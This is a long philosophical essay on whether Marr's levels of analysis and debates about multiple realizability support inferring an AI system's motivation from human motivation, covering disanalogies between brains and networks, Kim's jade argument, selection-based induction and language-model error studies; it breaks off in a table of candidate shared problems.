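# Marr's levels of analysis and inferences about motivation from brains to neural networks

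## Marr's three levels and the argument from shared problems

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing a system that processes information: by the problem it solves, by the procedure it uses to solve it, and by the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) developed them to study vision in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, but he meant them to apply to any information-processing device. Researchers now also apply them to artificial neural networks, the large webs of simple, adjustable units behind chatbots and most other modern AI.

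Marr's levels are also useful in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. Psychologists and neuroscientists know something about how people come to want things by learning from experience, but researchers disagree about whether that knowledge helps predict what AI systems will want. In this dispute, "motivation" means whatever inside a system selects among the outcomes it could bring about. The disanalogy objection is that brains and artificial networks differ too much for facts about human motivation to help. The computational-level reply, which draws on Marr, is that two systems that solve the same problem, perhaps by the same algorithm, may still be comparable even if they are made of different materials.

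### The cash register

Marr's main example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, one asks what the machine does and why. To explain why it adds rather than, for instance, multiplies, Marr starts from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the net spending on it to zero. These expectations correspond to familiar properties of addition, and according to Marr they pick it out as the right operation. A description at this level therefore states both the function and why it suits the task. The name is a little unfortunate, since "computational" here refers to the problem and not to computers.

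The algorithmic level covers the representations a system uses and the steps it performs on them. A cash register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry a one whenever a column comes to more than nine. It could also use binary, with different steps. Each notation makes some facts easier to see and others harder. Decimal numerals make it easy to recognize powers of ten but not powers of two, which are easy to recognize in binary. Roman numerals can represent the same quantities, but they make multiplication difficult.

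The implementation level is how the algorithm is physically carried out. Cash registers once used gears and now use transistors. A child who adds two numbers from right to left on paper may follow the same algorithm as the machine, but uses nerve cells and a pencil to carry it out. Marr also mentions a computer that two researchers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, which played noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose.

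Marr put the scheme as a set of questions, one group for each level:

- **Computational level:** What is the computation for, why is it the appropriate one, and what is the logic of the strategy behind it?
- **Algorithmic level:** How does the system represent its input and output, and by what algorithm does it get from one to the other?
- **Implementation level:** What physical arrangement realizes the representation and the algorithm?

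Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware influences the choice of algorithm. Brains can form many connections easily because fibres grow individually and in three dimensions. A brain therefore has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, which favours procedures that do many things in parallel. But there is still a wide choice at each level, and some phenomena need an explanation at one level more than at another. The coloured afterimage that follows staring at a lamp is mostly due to the eye's hardware. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. An explanation that mentioned only neurons would satisfy few people, because it would leave out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional interpretations.

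Marr gave the most weight to the computational level. In his view, someone who looks at nothing but neurons will no more explain perception than someone who looks at nothing but feathers will explain how birds fly. One has to understand aerodynamics before the shapes of feathers and wings begin to make sense. He argued that the computations underlying perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware that solves it. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow (2024) understandably reads this as insinuating that the computational level is superior to the others. The reply to the disanalogy objection adopts the same ranking, so it also risks treating the other two levels as details.

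### The disanalogy objection

The case for disanalogy rests on concrete differences between brains and language models, the networks that learn to predict and produce text. Modern networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* reports general agreement that this is biologically implausible. It also notes that artificial neurons are much simpler than living ones, and that a typical unit's output depends only on its present inputs, not earlier ones. *Ways LLMs Do and Don't Seem Like the Human Brain* points out that a language model's weights, the strengths of its connections, stay frozen while people use it, whereas human synapses keep changing throughout life. The learning signal also comes from a different source. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*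 describes a proposal by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that guide the learning. A language model gets most of its training from predicting text and inherits no such steering subsystem from evolution.

Marr answered a similar objection. Critics argued that brains work in parallel and computers serially, so we could learn little about one from the other. He replied that this difference belongs to the algorithmic level and is not fundamental, since anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten to run serially. It therefore gives no reason to think that a computer could not perform the tasks a brain performs. His answer seems right, but it concerns what a machine is able to do, such as recognize a face. The computational-level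 reply has to extend it to what a machine will try to bring about.

### The computational-level reply in two versions

No single author sets out the reply in full. The numbered premises below are a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom were not discussing motivation at all. The weak version relies on a shared problem:

1. The process that forms human motivation and the process that trains a given AI system solve the same problem.
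2. What a system computes depends more on its problem than on its physical construction.
3. Motivation is among the features that the problem shapes.
4. Therefore facts about human motivation are evidence about the AI system's motivation, although the two differ physically.

The strong version adds a shared algorithm and reaches a more detailed conclusion:

1. The two processes solve the same problem.
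2. They solve it by the same algorithm, with similar representations and similar steps.
3. Physical construction affects motivation only by way of the algorithm.
4. Therefore similar experience should produce similar motivation in both.

In the slide *What is the Relationship Between Biological Brains & AI?*, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher writes that the computational level is the same by definition for brains and AI systems that solve the same problems. This is true, but the definition cannot show that a particular brain and a particular network solve the same problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies an AI system's problem with its training objective, which for a language model is chiefly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. For humans, it uses optimal solutions to the pressures of an environment. These do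 not appear to be the same problem. One can make them match by describing both more vaguely, as "predict what comes next" or "adapt to feedback", but we can infer little about what any learner wants from a description vague enough to fit every learner.

The premise that the problem matters more than the hardware comes from Marr, and there is evidence that something like it holds for neural networks. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Their explanation is that 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text. The objective of predicting text had affected performance on a task where the frequency of a number should make no difference. This shows that one can start from a training problem and predict something odd about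 the resulting system, though the prediction here is about a pattern of errors.

Marr, Kanwisher and Ku and colleagues give no argument for moving from shared problems to shared motivation. Marr was writing about perception, and his bird comparison shows how little the problem a system solves can reveal about its motivation. Aerodynamics explains how a bird stays in the air, but not why a swallow flies to Africa and a pigeon does not.

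The strong version of the argument depends on whether brains and AI systems use similar algorithms, which Kanwisher calls an empirical question. Her slide lists findings that representations in networks resemble those in brains for visual recognition, for hearing speech and music, and for language, but none of her examples concerns motivation. She considers a match significant when it occurs despite very different hardware, and allows that hardware may matter for a computation when the representations don't match.

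A shared problem does not deliver a shared algorithm either. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long study of whether AI systems could be conscious, give the relation between the levels a mathematical form. They treat each level as a space of possible states and connect the spaces by two maps:

$$g: S_{\text{impl}} \to S_{\text{alg}}, \qquad h: S_{\text{alg}} \to S_{\text{comp}}$$

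The map $g$ takes each physical state to the algorithmic state it realizes, and $h$ takes each algorithmic state to the function it computes. Both maps are many-to-one, a relation that philosophers call multiple realizability. Two physically identical systems therefore run the same algorithm and compute the same function, but systems that compute the same function can run different algorithms, and systems that run the same algorithm can differ physically. For example, bubble sort and merge sort can both sort the same list of names, and a person who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which program had produced which. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both fitted the same computational theory, but psychological experiments then showed that the brain does not use the earlier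 one.

Cameron Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* goes furthest towards the strong version for motivation. Berg proposes that researchers identify the algorithms in the human brain that make people care about and cooperate with one another, then build refined versions of them into a future AI. Because engineers would put the shared algorithms there deliberately, Berg does not have to claim that existing networks already work as brains do. Several readers doubted that the algorithms would be enough. One objected that we trust certain adults because they have spent decades among other people, being judged, negotiating, caring and receiving care. Berg answered that young children and even chimpanzees help others without such a history, so experience probably refines something already in place. Another reader asked whether human kindness holds up only among agents of roughly equal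 power. Berg had given that question little thought, but it is a serious one, because an AI with the brain's prosocial algorithms might still be in a position that no human has ever occupied.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most readers of Marr attend to the "what" of the computational level and forget the "why", which includes the system's environment. Their example is a brainstem network that helps to control the eyes. It receives signals for eye velocity and outputs signals for eye position, which amounts to mathematical integration. Integration works because the distance an eye has travelled is the integral of its velocity over time. If Bechtel and Shagrir are right, two systems with matching inputs and outputs may still have different problems because their environments differ. Chandaria and colleagues instead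 equate Marr's computational level with input-output behaviour alone, which makes a shared problem easier to establish but less informative.

### What counts as implementation in a neural network

The claim that brains and neural networks differ only in implementation can mean different things, depending on who assigns Marr's levels to the network. Defenders of the comparison may be tempted to make this claim, which would be clear enough if it were about a cash register.

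Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons, their circuits and the activity of groups of units at the implementation level, alongside the brain's neural circuits. A circuit is a set of connected units that together do a recognizable job, such as copying a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead places a network's architecture, the overall plan of its units and connections, at the algorithmic level with the learning procedure. The implementation level then includes only software and hardware, such as the graphics chips that do the arithmetic.

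In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) place network architecture at the implementation level in one analysis and at the algorithm level in another. They first analyse DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its problem is to choose actions that maximize reward, and its algorithm is Q-learning, a way of improving estimates of future reward after each step of play. The network architecture belongs to the implementation. They then separately analyse the convolutional network that processes the screen image in DQN. Here the convolutional architecture is the algorithm, and the implementation is the choice between an ordinary processor and one or more graphics chips. Hamrick and Mohamed consider the two analyses consistent because the levels can be applied to a whole system and again to each of its components. They expect readers to disagree with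 their assignments and regard the disagreement as useful because it exposes hidden assumptions.

Chandaria and colleagues think the implementation level covers too much, so they divide it into three. The top level is the system's intrinsic causal structure, the actual pattern of cause and effect in the physical device. The next is organismic functions, and the lowest is the coupling between an organism and its environment. They divide it this way because theories of consciousness disagree about which of these matters, but the division is just as helpful for studying motivation. A person who feels hungry has a body that needs food. On Marr's three-level scheme, as Chandaria and colleagues read it, a neural network's lack of a body would count as a difference in implementation, and so would seem about as important as the make of the chip it runs on.

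"Only the implementation differs" can thus mean at least three things. If implementation means chips and cells, the sentence implies that brains and networks share an architecture and a learning procedure. That is a bold claim about present language models, given the doubts about backpropagation in brains. If implementation includes circuits, the claim is easier to accept but gives less support to inferences from brains to networks, because it allows the circuits to differ. Whether that difference matters depends on whether a network's circuits can be altered without changing its representations and processing steps. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and some philosophers doubt that the levels can be cleanly separated in brains. If implementation also includes the body and its interactions with the world, the sentence sets aside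 much of what a psychologist would mention first in explaining why people want food, warmth or company.

Whether a difference in implementation matters also depends on the property in question. Chandaria and colleagues note that a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anything wet, because wetness is a physical property that the simulation leaves out, whereas a simulation of a pocket calculator really does add, because addition doesn't depend on a particular material. Motivation seems more like addition if it is defined by its role in selecting among outcomes. Even then, a network's motivation need not resemble ours, just as two genuine calculators can display different numbers.

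### The learning process and the learned system

Marr's levels can be applied to either the learning process, which is the procedure that changes a brain or neural network, or the learned system, which is the brain or network that results. This further ambiguity does not arise with the cash register, because engineers built it to add and it never learned anything. Hamrick and Mohamed mention a proposal by Poggio to add learning to Marr's scheme as a level of its own. For the present question, it is simpler and sufficient to keep the three levels and say whether one is describing the learning process or the learned system.

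The learning process and the learned system can each be described at all three levels. In a language model, the problem for the learning process is to reduce errors in predicting text. The algorithm is backpropagation together with a rule for making many small corrections to the weights, and the implementation, on the narrow reading, is a large collection of chips. The learned system is the trained model. The problem it solves is less obvious. One might say it predicts text, answers questions, or completes whatever task a user has set. Nobody wrote its algorithm, which took shape during training, and identifying it can take researchers a great deal of work. In a brain, the learning process and the learned system are harder to separate, because learning continues while the learned system is in use.

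Systems with similar learning processes don't necessarily end up with similar algorithms, or vice versa. Two sisters who grow up in different countries have much the same learning process but may end up speaking different languages. A child who discovers the unbeatable method for noughts and crosses for herself plays by the same algorithm as the Tinkertoy machine, but the machine didn't learn that algorithm, because its builders gave it.

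Given this distinction, the differences behind the disanalogy objection are of several kinds. Backpropagation belongs to the algorithm of the learning process. When the weights are frozen, the learning process has stopped but the learned system still runs. Most ways of assigning features to Marr's levels place the simplicity of artificial neurons at the implementation level. The brain's inherited reward signals are part of the problem that its learning process has to solve, so this difference is at Marr's computational level, and arguing that hardware is unimportant does not address it. Someone who wants to use the computational-level reply against the whole list would need to show, for each difference, that it does not affect motivation.

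### Reward function, value function and motivation

Three terms from the study of learning are easy to run together, partly because everyday speech uses "reward", "value" and "what someone is after" almost interchangeably. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to outcomes during learning. Engineers may write it, as in DQN, where it comes from the score of the game, or evolution may build it into a brain. A value function is a learned estimate of future reward. In the usual notation, the value of a situation $s$ is

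$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

where $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the rewards to come, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways things might go, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value function in this sense is not the same thing as a person's values, such as honesty or loyalty. Motivation is whatever selects among the outcomes that a system could bring about.

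A woman stops at a bakery every morning on her way to work. Her brain's reward function, which she did not choose, gives a high score to the taste of sugar and butter. After a few weeks she has a value function as well. The smell at the corner of the street has come to predict the pastry, so she cheers up before she has eaten anything. Neither function settles what her motivation is. She may want the pastry, a chat with the baker, or ten quiet minutes before the office. On an ordinary morning any of these would take her into the bakery, so her behaviour does not reveal which is at work. If the baker moved to a shop across town that sells only bread, where she went next would give us some evidence of her motivation.

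In DQN the three correspond closely. The game score provides the reward, the network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the trained program takes the action with the highest estimate, so researchers can identify the numbers that determine its choices. Most of a language model's training, by contrast, is imitation learning, in which it learns to produce the text that appears in examples. This stage has no reward function in the ordinary sense, though developers usually add a later stage of reinforcement learning, which does. Both stages shape the same weights, and no labelled component holds the model's estimates of future reward or its aims.

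The computational-level reply draws a conclusion about motivation, but the similarities between brains and AI systems that are easiest to establish are in their reward functions and in how their value functions form. These similarities may not be enough to show that the motivations are also similar. The woman at the bakery has a colleague who likes butter as much as she does and stops there as often, yet he may not notice when the baker leaves.

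## Multiple realizability and when evidence carries over

Applied to minds, multiple realizability means that physically different mechanisms, or realizers, can produce the same kind of mental state. The computational-level reply depends on something like this being true, but it must also use what we know about motivation in people as evidence about a network. Philosophers who accept multiple realizability have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether evidence can carry over in this way.

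### The argument against identifying minds with brains

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, argued that anyone who thinks pain is a brain state has to name a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He allowed that the same physical state might have evolved more than once, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the brain-state theory is meant to cover every mental state, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one, and suggested hunger as a candidate.

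The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in a form close to this:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, identified by its causes, its effects and its connections with other states. He modelled an organism as an abstract machine with a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the possible next states and movements. The table does not specify what the states are physically. He suggested that to feel pain, a creature must be able to learn from experience and have something like a "preference function", which ranks outcomes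 and places inputs that signal damage very low. The theory therefore included something close to motivation from the start.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to the sciences other than physics. His example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People may pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike items joined by "or". Such a list is very unlikely to appear in a law of physics, yet economists can still generalize about payments. Fodor thought that psychology was probably in the same position, and that automata without neurons could fit its descriptions.

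### From "it could" to "it does"

If Putnam and Fodor are right, the same motivation that moves a person could exist in silicon. This removes an obstacle to the computational-level reply. Someone who thinks that wanting is a certain state of nerve cells has to deny that a network wants anything, whatever the network does. Someone who accepts multiple realizability can give some probability to the network sharing a person's motivation. But the thesis does not determine how high that probability should be, and it is just as compatible with the network having a different motivation or none.

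The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes multiple realizability, which is about what is possible, from multiple realization, which is about what has actually happened. For example, people can play chess with coconuts in the sand, as McGrath and Russin point out in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024), but finding a few coconuts on a beach is no reason to think that a game is in progress.

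Putnam noted that when two systems behave alike, we have some reason to suspect that their functional organization is similar, and a much weaker reason to suspect that their physical details are. This inference works fairly well for an octopus that pulls away from something hot, but less well for a language model, because training adjusts the model to write as people do, using whatever internal mechanism produces that result. We would expect it to write sentences like "I would love to see the sea" whether or not anything inside it resembles a wish.

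### Jade

Suppose, though, that a network really does have desires. It might seem to follow that what psychologists have learned about desire applies to it. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives a reason to doubt this. His argument turns on whether a property is projectible, meaning that observing it in some members of a kind is evidence about the other members. He begins with jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures:

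1. Imagine that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. "Jade is green" looks like a well-supported law.
2. They then go back through the records and discover that every piece was jadeite.
3. The records strongly support "jadeite is green", but they have no bearing on "nephrite is green".
4. "Jade is green" amounts to both claims together, so it is not well supported after all, even though every observation fitted it.
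5. Jade is therefore not a kind that lets us generalize from some members to the rest.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, makes the same point with a medical example. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, without exception. Everyone with arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus". If the 50,000 cases supported the claim that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus at all. The reason is a simple piece of logic:

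$$\forall x\,\big((Fx \lor Hx) \to Gx\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\,(Hx \to Gx)$$

If everything that is $F$ or $H$ is also $G$, then every $H$ is $G$. Anyone who lets evidence about $F$s confirm the combined claim therefore reaches a conclusion about $H$s without any evidence about $H$s.

Evidence can carry over within a category even when the category is described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet a green emerald from Africa is still evidence about emeralds elsewhere. Kim's explanation is that emeralds from different places resemble one another in the relevant way, whereas jadeite and nephrite do not.

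Kim thinks that pain may well be like jade. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If so, this is true because of how the human brain is wired. Martians who are wired differently might also feel pain, but we could not expect random pains to make them anxious just because they make us anxious. He concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general. This is awkward for Fodor, because it follows partly from his own claim that the realizers have little in common. The more the realizers of a mental state differ, the less we can learn about one from another.

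The same worry applies to desire. People generally stop wanting soup after a couple of bowls. Suppose that a network has a state that selects among outcomes as a desire does. Should we expect this state to weaken once the network has had plenty of the outcome it selects? In people, a full stomach and various hormones reduce appetite. If satisfaction works only through such bodily mechanisms, then evidence from people doesn't carry over to the network, just as evidence from samples of jadeite doesn't carry over to nephrite.

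One could answer that a state that never fades is not a desire, much as Putnam writes that we would not count an animal as thirsty unless drinking satisfied it. But then we would have to check that the network's state fades before calling it a desire, and we would have learned nothing about it in advance from human psychology.

### Realizers that differ and realizers that do not

In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro posed a related dilemma, which Weiskopf sets out in *The functional unity of special science kinds*. Two things that do the same job either differ in the properties that enable them to do it or they do not. Two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, pull corks in the same way, so they are not different realizations of a corkscrew. A winged corkscrew does work differently from a waiter's corkscrew, but Shapiro argued that the two are then different kinds of thing,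 and that a law covering such different kinds will be "numbingly dull". One of his examples of such a law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that all mousetraps can catch mice.

The computational-level reply faces this dilemma when applied to motivation. If desire works the same way in a network as in a person, evidence about people carries over, but appealing to multiple realizability is not enough to show that it does work the same way. If it works differently, the two may share only what the definition of desire guarantees, which is that both select among outcomes. We already knew that about the network when we called its state a desire.

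Weiskopf replies that different mechanisms can share more than a definition. The eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals both use lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated cell dampens the signals from its neighbours and so sharpens edges. In the crab, the inhibition is carried by a seemingly random tangle of nerve fibres, with histamine as the chemical messenger. Mammals use an orderly layer of cells and a different messenger, and silicon retinas produce lateral inhibition without any chemical messenger. Crabs and mammals also both see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, though Weiskopf warns that it may be wrong. The shared illusion is far from a dull law, because the definition of an eye doesn't imply that its owner will see Mach bands.

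The example gives the reply some support, but mainly the version that assumes a shared algorithm. If the standard explanation is right, the stripes are a side effect of a procedure that crabs and mammals share. Someone who knew only that both animals needed to see could hardly have predicted the stripes.

### Selection and design as grounds for induction

Fodor (1997), in *Special sciences*, a sequel to his earlier paper, answered by distinguishing closed lists from open ones. As Block reports the argument, jade is a closed list because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain is an open list because there could be silicon pains even if there are none now. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, because if two unlike minerals are too varied to generalize about, an open-ended collection of unlike realizers should be even harder to generalize about.

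A more promising reply is that physically different realizers may behave alike for a reason. Block and the philosopher David Papineau both appeal to selection. *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* (Godman, 2015) describes how Papineau applies the idea to pain. Octopuses and people may feel pain using different cells, but in both, injury causes pain, and pain leads the animal to avoid whatever injured it. Animals that ignored their injuries would tend to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection favoured mechanisms with these causes and effects, whatever they were made of. A biologist who had seen the pattern in one species would therefore have good reason to expect it in the other.

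Block adds that learning and deliberate design can have a similar effect. Schoolchildren come to understand fractions by various routes but often end up with the same mental structures. Pens work on several principles, but we can be fairly sure that the next one will not dissolve in its own ink. The laws of nature also limit the ways to build a complicated thing. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but real thinking takes more structure than a teacup has. If selection favours a function and the laws of nature leave few ways to achieve it, the things that perform it may be alike even in respects that selection never favoured. Block admits that we do not know how tight these limits are.

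On this view it is a mistake to ask simply whether desire is projectible, because the answer depends on which feature of desire one has in mind. Block separates features that come from selection, learning or design, together with the limits on construction, from those that come from the peculiarities of a particular realizer. He takes his best example of a designed feature from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit and reaches into the bowl for another like it will probably pick one that seems similar. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new thing like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially:

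$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two things in a psychological space, where similar things lie close together, and $k$ sets how fast the probability falls as that distance grows. The pattern held for pigeons responding to colours and for people responding to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would expect to find it even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

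His example of a peculiarity is the pain that pilots in unpressurized planes reported during the Second World War, which US Air Force dentists linked to earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. Natural selection is very unlikely to have favoured this pain, since it arises only in aeroplanes. It probably results from how human nerves happen to work, so there is little reason to expect anything like it in a creature with a different nervous system.

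Shared selection is the best support this debate offers for the computational-level reply. Kim asked why evidence about one realizer should bear on a physically different one, and shared selection gives a reason that doesn't require the two to be physically alike. It also fits Marr's computational level, which covers why a system computes what it does. For a neural network, a training process or an engineer might play the selecting role that natural selection played for the octopus.

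The support is limited, however. Godman objects that selection gives us reason to expect only the selected function, and that any further resemblance between mechanisms grouped by that function would be an accident. Given the Disney Principle, this may be too pessimistic, but we don't know by how much. An inference from people to networks therefore requires that similar selection acted on both, and that it favoured the specific property we want to infer.

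Evidence about the fading of desire carries over from brains to networks only if selection favoured, in both, goals that stop motivating the system once it attains them. Selection for pursuing goals in general is not enough. For people the requirement is plausibly met, since ancestors who went on eating after a good meal would have neglected water, sleep and predators. A language model has no such history. Its training may well favour convincing descriptions of a guest who declines a third helping, but describing that guest does not require a desire that fades. Whether a later stage of training favours anything closer to such a desire depends on what that stage selects for.

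Even the human side of the comparison is less certain than it seems, because plausible stories about evolution are easy to invent. Block uses the example of pain distracting us. The distraction can be useful because it draws attention to an injury, but a person with a sprained ankle who is being chased by a bear would do better to concentrate on escaping. People also cross and uncross their legs in response to discomfort without any obvious use of attention. Selection may have favoured the distraction, or it may be a by-product of something else, and Block writes that for most traits we are not in a position to know.

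Godman proposes copying as another basis for induction. Religions, ideologies and folk wisdom can persist in people whose brains differ, because people learn them from one another. Copying can also preserve many features together, so knowing one Buddhist's outlook gives us evidence about several aspects of another's. This account might suit language models better than an appeal to selection, since they learn from a great deal of human writing. But Godman is discussing social learning among cultural creatures, and it is not obvious that a system that copies what people write also copies their motives for writing it.

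### Why the realizer still matters to research

Many who accept multiple realizability have concluded from it that researchers can study the mind without paying attention to the brain. McGrath and Russin argue that this conflates two kinds of autonomy. Ontological autonomy means that mental kinds are not identical to physical kinds. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind independently of whatever realizes it. Multiple realizability, with a few plausible assumptions, gives psychology ontological autonomy but not methodological autonomy.

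In chess, a coconut or an icon on a screen can serve as a pawn, so a pawn can't be defined by its material. A player who already knows the rules can ignore such details when deciding how to move, but the details can help someone who has never heard of chess work out the rules by watching. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. A game with coconuts might not offer this clue, but the clue is still useful on an ordinary board.

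Researchers who study motivation are in the visitor's position because they lack a full set of rules for how a person or a language model settles on one outcome over another. Evidence from neurons and artificial units may help them find those rules, so a defender of the computational-level reply cannot dismiss an inconvenient discovery about a network's insides as mere implementation. McGrath and Russin criticize Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn for dismissing neural networks in a similar way in 1988. Even if a network implements something psychologists had already described, its details may show that they described it wrongly.

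### Doubts about actual cases

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization is as common as its supporters think. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that successful neuroscience counts against it. Researchers have worked out the parts of visual processing by studying several species, on the assumption that those species share the same mechanisms. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely, so that a person and an octopus both count as hungry, but describe brain states so finely that small differences make two states distinct. They argued that when mental and brain states are described in the same amount of detail, mental and neural kinds match across species.

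McGrath and Russin agree that neuroscience is useful to psychology, but deny that this refutes multiple realization, since a brain can teach us about the mind even if other things could perform the same functions. They add that the argument about level of detail is more convincing for animals than for machines. To find a prefrontal cortex in an artificial network, one would have to define it purely by what it does, and then it would be as multiply realizable as any mental state. Still, matching the level of detail is a useful check on claims about AI. For example, saying that a chatbot and a nurse both want to help describes them so loosely that the description also fits a guide dog.

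Shapiro and Thomas Polger set stricter conditions in a 2016 book, which they summarize in *On Multiple Realization* on the Blog of the APA. For two things to count as different realizers of one kind, some system of classification must group them together and another must separate them. The features that separate them must be among those that let them do the shared job, and the difference must go beyond ordinary variation within the kind. A digital watch and an analogue watch meet these conditions, but two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not, and an hourglass is too unlike a watch to qualify. Polger and Shapiro argue that the usual evidence, including evidence from artificial intelligence, often falls well short of this standard, although they accept that some mental capacities may have several realizers.

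The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment on ferrets that shows how an apparent case of multiple realizability can fail. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but markedly less well than ordinary ferrets, so Shapiro denies that their rewired brains provide a different mechanism for the same capacity. In support of multiple realizability, the philosopher Carrie Figdor cites brain-imaging studies in which different areas are active when different people perform the same task, and sometimes when one person performs it on different occasions.

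Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that multiple realization owes much of its appeal to the idea that thinking is computation. Programs can run on many different machines, so if thinking is a program, it should be able to run on many different machines too. They object that a process can resemble computation without being computation. We can describe digestion as a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but that is a poor reason to regard stomachs as computers. The philosopher Rosa Cao has a separate objection, which starts from the detailed workings of neurons.

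If these doubts are justified, they both help and hurt the computational-level reply. When a mental kind has few realizers, anything that belongs to it probably works much as we do, which greatly weakens Kim's worry about jade. But a language model is then less likely to belong to the kind at all. A model can more easily belong to a kind with many realizers, but we then learn less about the model from its membership.

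## What a shared problem fixes about motivation and what it leaves open

If a common history of selection is the best reason to expect a network to resemble a person, then how much resemblance we should expect depends heavily on what selection favoured in each. Marr thought we can learn a good deal about a system from the problem it solves, even when we know nothing about its mechanism. Researchers have tested this idea on language models with some success, although they studied mistakes rather than motives.

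### Predicting behaviour from a problem

GPT-4's trouble with lists of 29 letters, mentioned earlier, comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They started from the training problem, predicting the next token, and asked what errors a system shaped by it ought to make. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a good predictor gives to an answer $a$ after a question $q$ is

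$$P(a \mid q) \propto P(q \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Here $P(q \mid a)$ measures how well the question fits the answer, and $P(a)$ is how common the answer is in text. When someone counts letters, only the fit should matter, because exactly one number is right. But if the model's count is slightly uncertain, how common the answer is also matters. Suppose a list has 29 letters and the fit favours 29 over 30 by three to two. If 30 is five times as common in text, the odds become three to ten, and the model will probably answer 30.

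The results fitted this reasoning. In addition to the gap in counting, GPT-4 showed a gap in decoding messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues predicted this without looking inside the network. Ku and colleagues, who include McCoy, note that the training objective is one of the few things about a language model that we understand well, because engineers write it themselves.

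These figures are now out of date. Later in 2024, McCoy and several co-workers repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning before it answers. It did much better, but it still made more mistakes when the right answer was improbable, and it took longer to reach such answers. Current models can count the letters by writing a line of code. The o1 result is still useful because the extra training had given the model a second problem, getting answers right, without removing the traces of the first.

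Ku and colleagues also describe a finding closer to motivation. When language models reason step by step before choosing between gambles, they nearly always pick the one with the highest average payout. Without that reasoning, their choices are erratic and sometimes do not depend on the probabilities at all. The training problem is the same in both cases, so we can't predict which gamble a model will take from that problem alone.

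### Which problem brains and networks share

The computational-level reply needs a problem that brains and networks both solve. Several candidates are plausible:

| Problem | In people | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive fitness | Natural selection works on it over many generations | No close counterpart, though developers copy and extend successful models |
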